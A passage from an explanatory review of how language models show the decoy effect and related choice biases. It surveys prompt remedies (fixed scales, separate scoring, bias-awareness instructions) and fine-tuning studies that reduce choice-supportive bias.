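Schoner accepts that some reversals are justified and proposes identifying them by removing the added option and checking whether the new ranking remains. Someone shopping for a family car might see a BMW on the list and realise that handling matters. That buyer will still care about handling after the BMW is removed, so the new ranking should remain. A reversal that comes only from scaling disappears when the option that caused it is removed.

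An experimenter could try this on a language model by telling it that C has withdrawn and asking again. If the preference for A disappeared, the model had learned nothing lasting from C. A preference that remained would be harder to interpret, because C's numbers would still be in the conversation.

### Steps that keep the decoy out

Schoner traces the problem to the idea that one criterion can be more important than another in the abstract. A weight is an exchange rate between units, so "equally important" has no definite meaning until someone says what is being exchanged. Holder likewise blames scaling scores to the list of options and choosing weights without looking at the scales, and suggests scoring options on objective scales. Mazurek and Calvo also recommend scales that don't depend on the options. *TOPSIS-RAD* (2026) applies the same remedy to a method that ranks options by their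 distance from an ideal and a worst case, which need to stay fixed when the list changes.

For a recruiter's prompt, that advice leads to four steps:

1. Set the weights and scales before any candidate appears, for example one point for each year of either kind of experience.
2. Drop any candidate whom another one dominates.
3. Score each remaining candidate alone.
4. Compare the scores, and report a tie as a tie.

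The first step matters most because, when each year is worth one point no matter who applies, C can't change A's score or B's. Dropping C guards against later mistakes, but it wouldn't fix a bad scale, since scaling from lowest to highest ties A with the stronger B even without C. Dropping C also discards anything the model might learn from it about a user who has made a vague request.

No study appears to have tested all four steps together on a model facing a decoy. The long warning in the hiring study recommended the first two and failed, but the models could write only one letter, so they couldn't carry out the steps. Reasoning before looking at the answer options did help on questions about what other people believe. Models could probably identify C as the dominated candidate to drop, since those in the June 2026 investment tests almost always recognised a worse option. It is unknown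 whether crossing C out in writing is enough, because its numbers stay in the prompt. Software could instead remove C and send the model a fresh prompt with only A and B.

Separate scoring has the most evidence behind it, but that evidence is mixed. When Rajput and colleagues asked Jev one yes/no question per label, the odds between labels barely moved, but accuracy fell. *Prism-1* (2026), a paper on scoring options independently of one another, explains why less drastic fixes fall short. Some methods make a model ignore the order of the options, but its decision still depends on tokens computed from all of them, so it can still violate Luce's choice axiom, the principle behind IIA.

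The loss of accuracy can be large. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) had GPT-5 judge 7,000 pairs of answers, both by scoring each answer separately from 0 to 100 and by comparing the two directly. Separate scoring produced ties on 59.8% of the pairs, and direct comparison on 3.9%. Counting the ties, effective accuracy was 60.5% with separate scoring and 80.6% with direct comparison. When the scores tied but one answer was better, direct comparison was right 78.5% of the time, so GPT-5 could often tell apart answers that it had scored the same.

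Some of this comes from asking for a score without saying what the numbers mean. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) notes that rating items separately requires a scale defined in advance, while comparing them in pairs does not. Ratings on a scale from 0 to 10 clustered between 5 and 7 unless the model was pushed to use the whole scale. Separate rating took 2,400 calls, and comparing pairs took 32,000. Nurses are easier to score than essays because a nurse's score is a sum of years, and a tie between A and B is a real tie.

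Seeing several cases together can also help. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) tested how far ChatGPT copies human reluctance to risk a loss when it decides whether to accept lotteries. When ChatGPT answered for all six lotteries at once instead of one at a time, it copied this reluctance only where the possible gain and loss were equal. In those lotteries, expected value favours neither answer, much as adding years favours neither A nor B. The result doesn't contradict the case for scoring candidates alone, because each lottery was a separate decision, whereas candidates compete for one job. It does suggest that outside influences affect choices when the options are tied.

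Free-form reasoning may work better than a rigid template for the steps. *More or Less Wrong* (2025) gave models questions that compare quantities, worded with cues such as "more" or "less", and counted errors in the direction of the cue. Free-form step-by-step reasoning brought most of these error rates below 30%, while structured steps in a fixed data format were less robust. Models often solved the problem correctly but then phrased the answer with the cue word from the question. It is therefore worth using ordinary software for the last step of a comparison, since it can pick the largest of three numbers regardless of the wording.

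### Naming the bias

A much simpler approach is to tell the model to be careful. In *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, Sumita, Takeuchi and Kashima (2024) borrowed two one-sentence instructions from crowdsourcing, where researchers give them to human raters. AwaRe names the bias, as in "Please answer the following question while being aware of order bias." SoPro tells the model to answer as it believes most people would.

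They tried both on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as judges of other models' answers, with 12,000 judgments for each of six biases, which did not include the decoy effect. The clearest results were for the bandwagon effect, where the prompt included a line such as "80% of people believe that System Star is better." The table shows the share of pairs in which the judge sided with the supposed majority both when the line favoured one answer and when it favoured the other. Random guessing would give 25%.

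| Instruction | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4% | 21.4% |
| Give a reason with the answer | 36.8% | 16.5% |
| SoPro: answer as most people would | 95.5% | 25.5% |
| AwaRe: be aware of the bias | 26.0% | 14.2% |

A one-sentence warning worked better than asking for reasons in both models, which again suggests that length is not what matters. SoPro, which tells the judge to follow the majority, made GPT-3.5's results much worse, as one would expect.

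AwaRe had much less effect on the other biases. Sumita and colleagues conclude that it reduced GPT-3.5's order bias, but the share of pairs in which the model's verdict followed position fell only from 24.2% to 23.6%, and GPT-4's share stayed at about 15%. GPT-3.5's preference for longer answers grew slightly under AwaRe. To use AwaRe, someone must also know in advance which bias to name.

The much longer warning in the hiring study may have failed because of the kind of bias involved. A model can ignore a separate sentence about what 80% of people believe, but it has to consider a decoy because the decoy is one of the candidates.

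Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, tested short and detailed instructions on twelve models, none newer than the GPT-4 and Claude 3 generation. The questions were classic tests of economic preferences, such as choices between gambles, and of beliefs about probability. One sentence asking the model to think of itself as a rational investor who uses expected utility raised the share of rational answers by 4.3 percentage points on preferences and 3.3 on beliefs. These gains were small, given that more than half of the answers to several preference questions had been irrational in the way people's are.

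They then tried more detailed instructions on three questions about gambles. One version spelled out the correct procedure, which was to list every possible level of wealth, assign each a utility, weight the utilities by probability and add them up. This did not help. Another version summarised the mistakes people make when they take risks and told the model to avoid them. This reduced rational answers by about 29% and increased human-like ones by about 20%.

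The first of these results is the best evidence against the idea that it matters what the model is told to work out, since the model was given the textbook procedure. Two details weaken this evidence. The procedure asks for a utility function without giving one, so the model still has to invent the numbers that decide the answer. And the sample prompt in Bini and colleagues' paper asks for the choice first and then an explanation of under 50 words. If the four-step version kept that format, the models had to choose before they could write out any calculation.

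The second result suggests that explaining the decoy effect to a model can make the effect stronger. Models learn by imitating text, so a description of human mistakes may lead them to answer the same way. *Mimicry without understanding* likewise concludes that accounts of human biases can make a model's own biases worse.

### Training the dependence out

A prompt has to work every time, but training could change the model's underlying tendency. In *Alleviating Choice Supportive Bias in LLM with Reasoning Dependency Generation*, Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried using training to reduce a different bias, the tendency to credit an option with more good qualities after choosing it, known as choice-supportive bias.

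Zhuang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1 on 2,500 examples generated by their method. In the first 2,000, the model judges the same feature once as part of the option it chose and once as part of one it rejected, and the right judgment is the same both times. The other 500 reward answers that stick to the stated facts.

In one test, a model picked one of five candidates and then described neutral features of each. GPT-4o scored the descriptions from −5 (unfavourable) to +5 (favourable). GPT-4o-mini's descriptions averaged 1.76 for the candidate it had picked and −2.54 for those it had rejected. After training, the averages were 0.13 and −0.10. Across the four models, the gap shrank by 94.3% on average.

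The other test checked whether the model could say which option a feature belonged to. The bias fell by 81.5% on average, partly because accuracy on the chosen option got worse. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on good features rose from 34% to 53% for rejected options but fell from 66% to 47% for the chosen one.

Chain-of-thought prompting, without any training, did nearly as well on the descriptions, reducing the gap by 88.2%. On the memory test it made the bias 104.7% worse on average, but this was because of Qwen3, whose average gap rose from only 0.036 to 0.220. The other three models improved by 15% to 50%. Written reasoning therefore helped a lot when the models had to judge features, but only unreliably when they had to recall them.

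The results also depended on the mix of training examples. Training on the 2,000 matched examples alone reduced the gap in descriptions by 88.2% but made the memory bias 20.5% worse. Training on the 500 factual examples alone improved both by smaller amounts.

Nobody seems to have built such a training set for decoys, though the design would be easy to adapt. Each pair of candidates would appear with and without a dominated third candidate, and the correct answer would stay the same. The examples would have to state the weights and scales, as the first of the four steps does. Otherwise the training could teach a model to ignore added options even when a vague request makes them informative.
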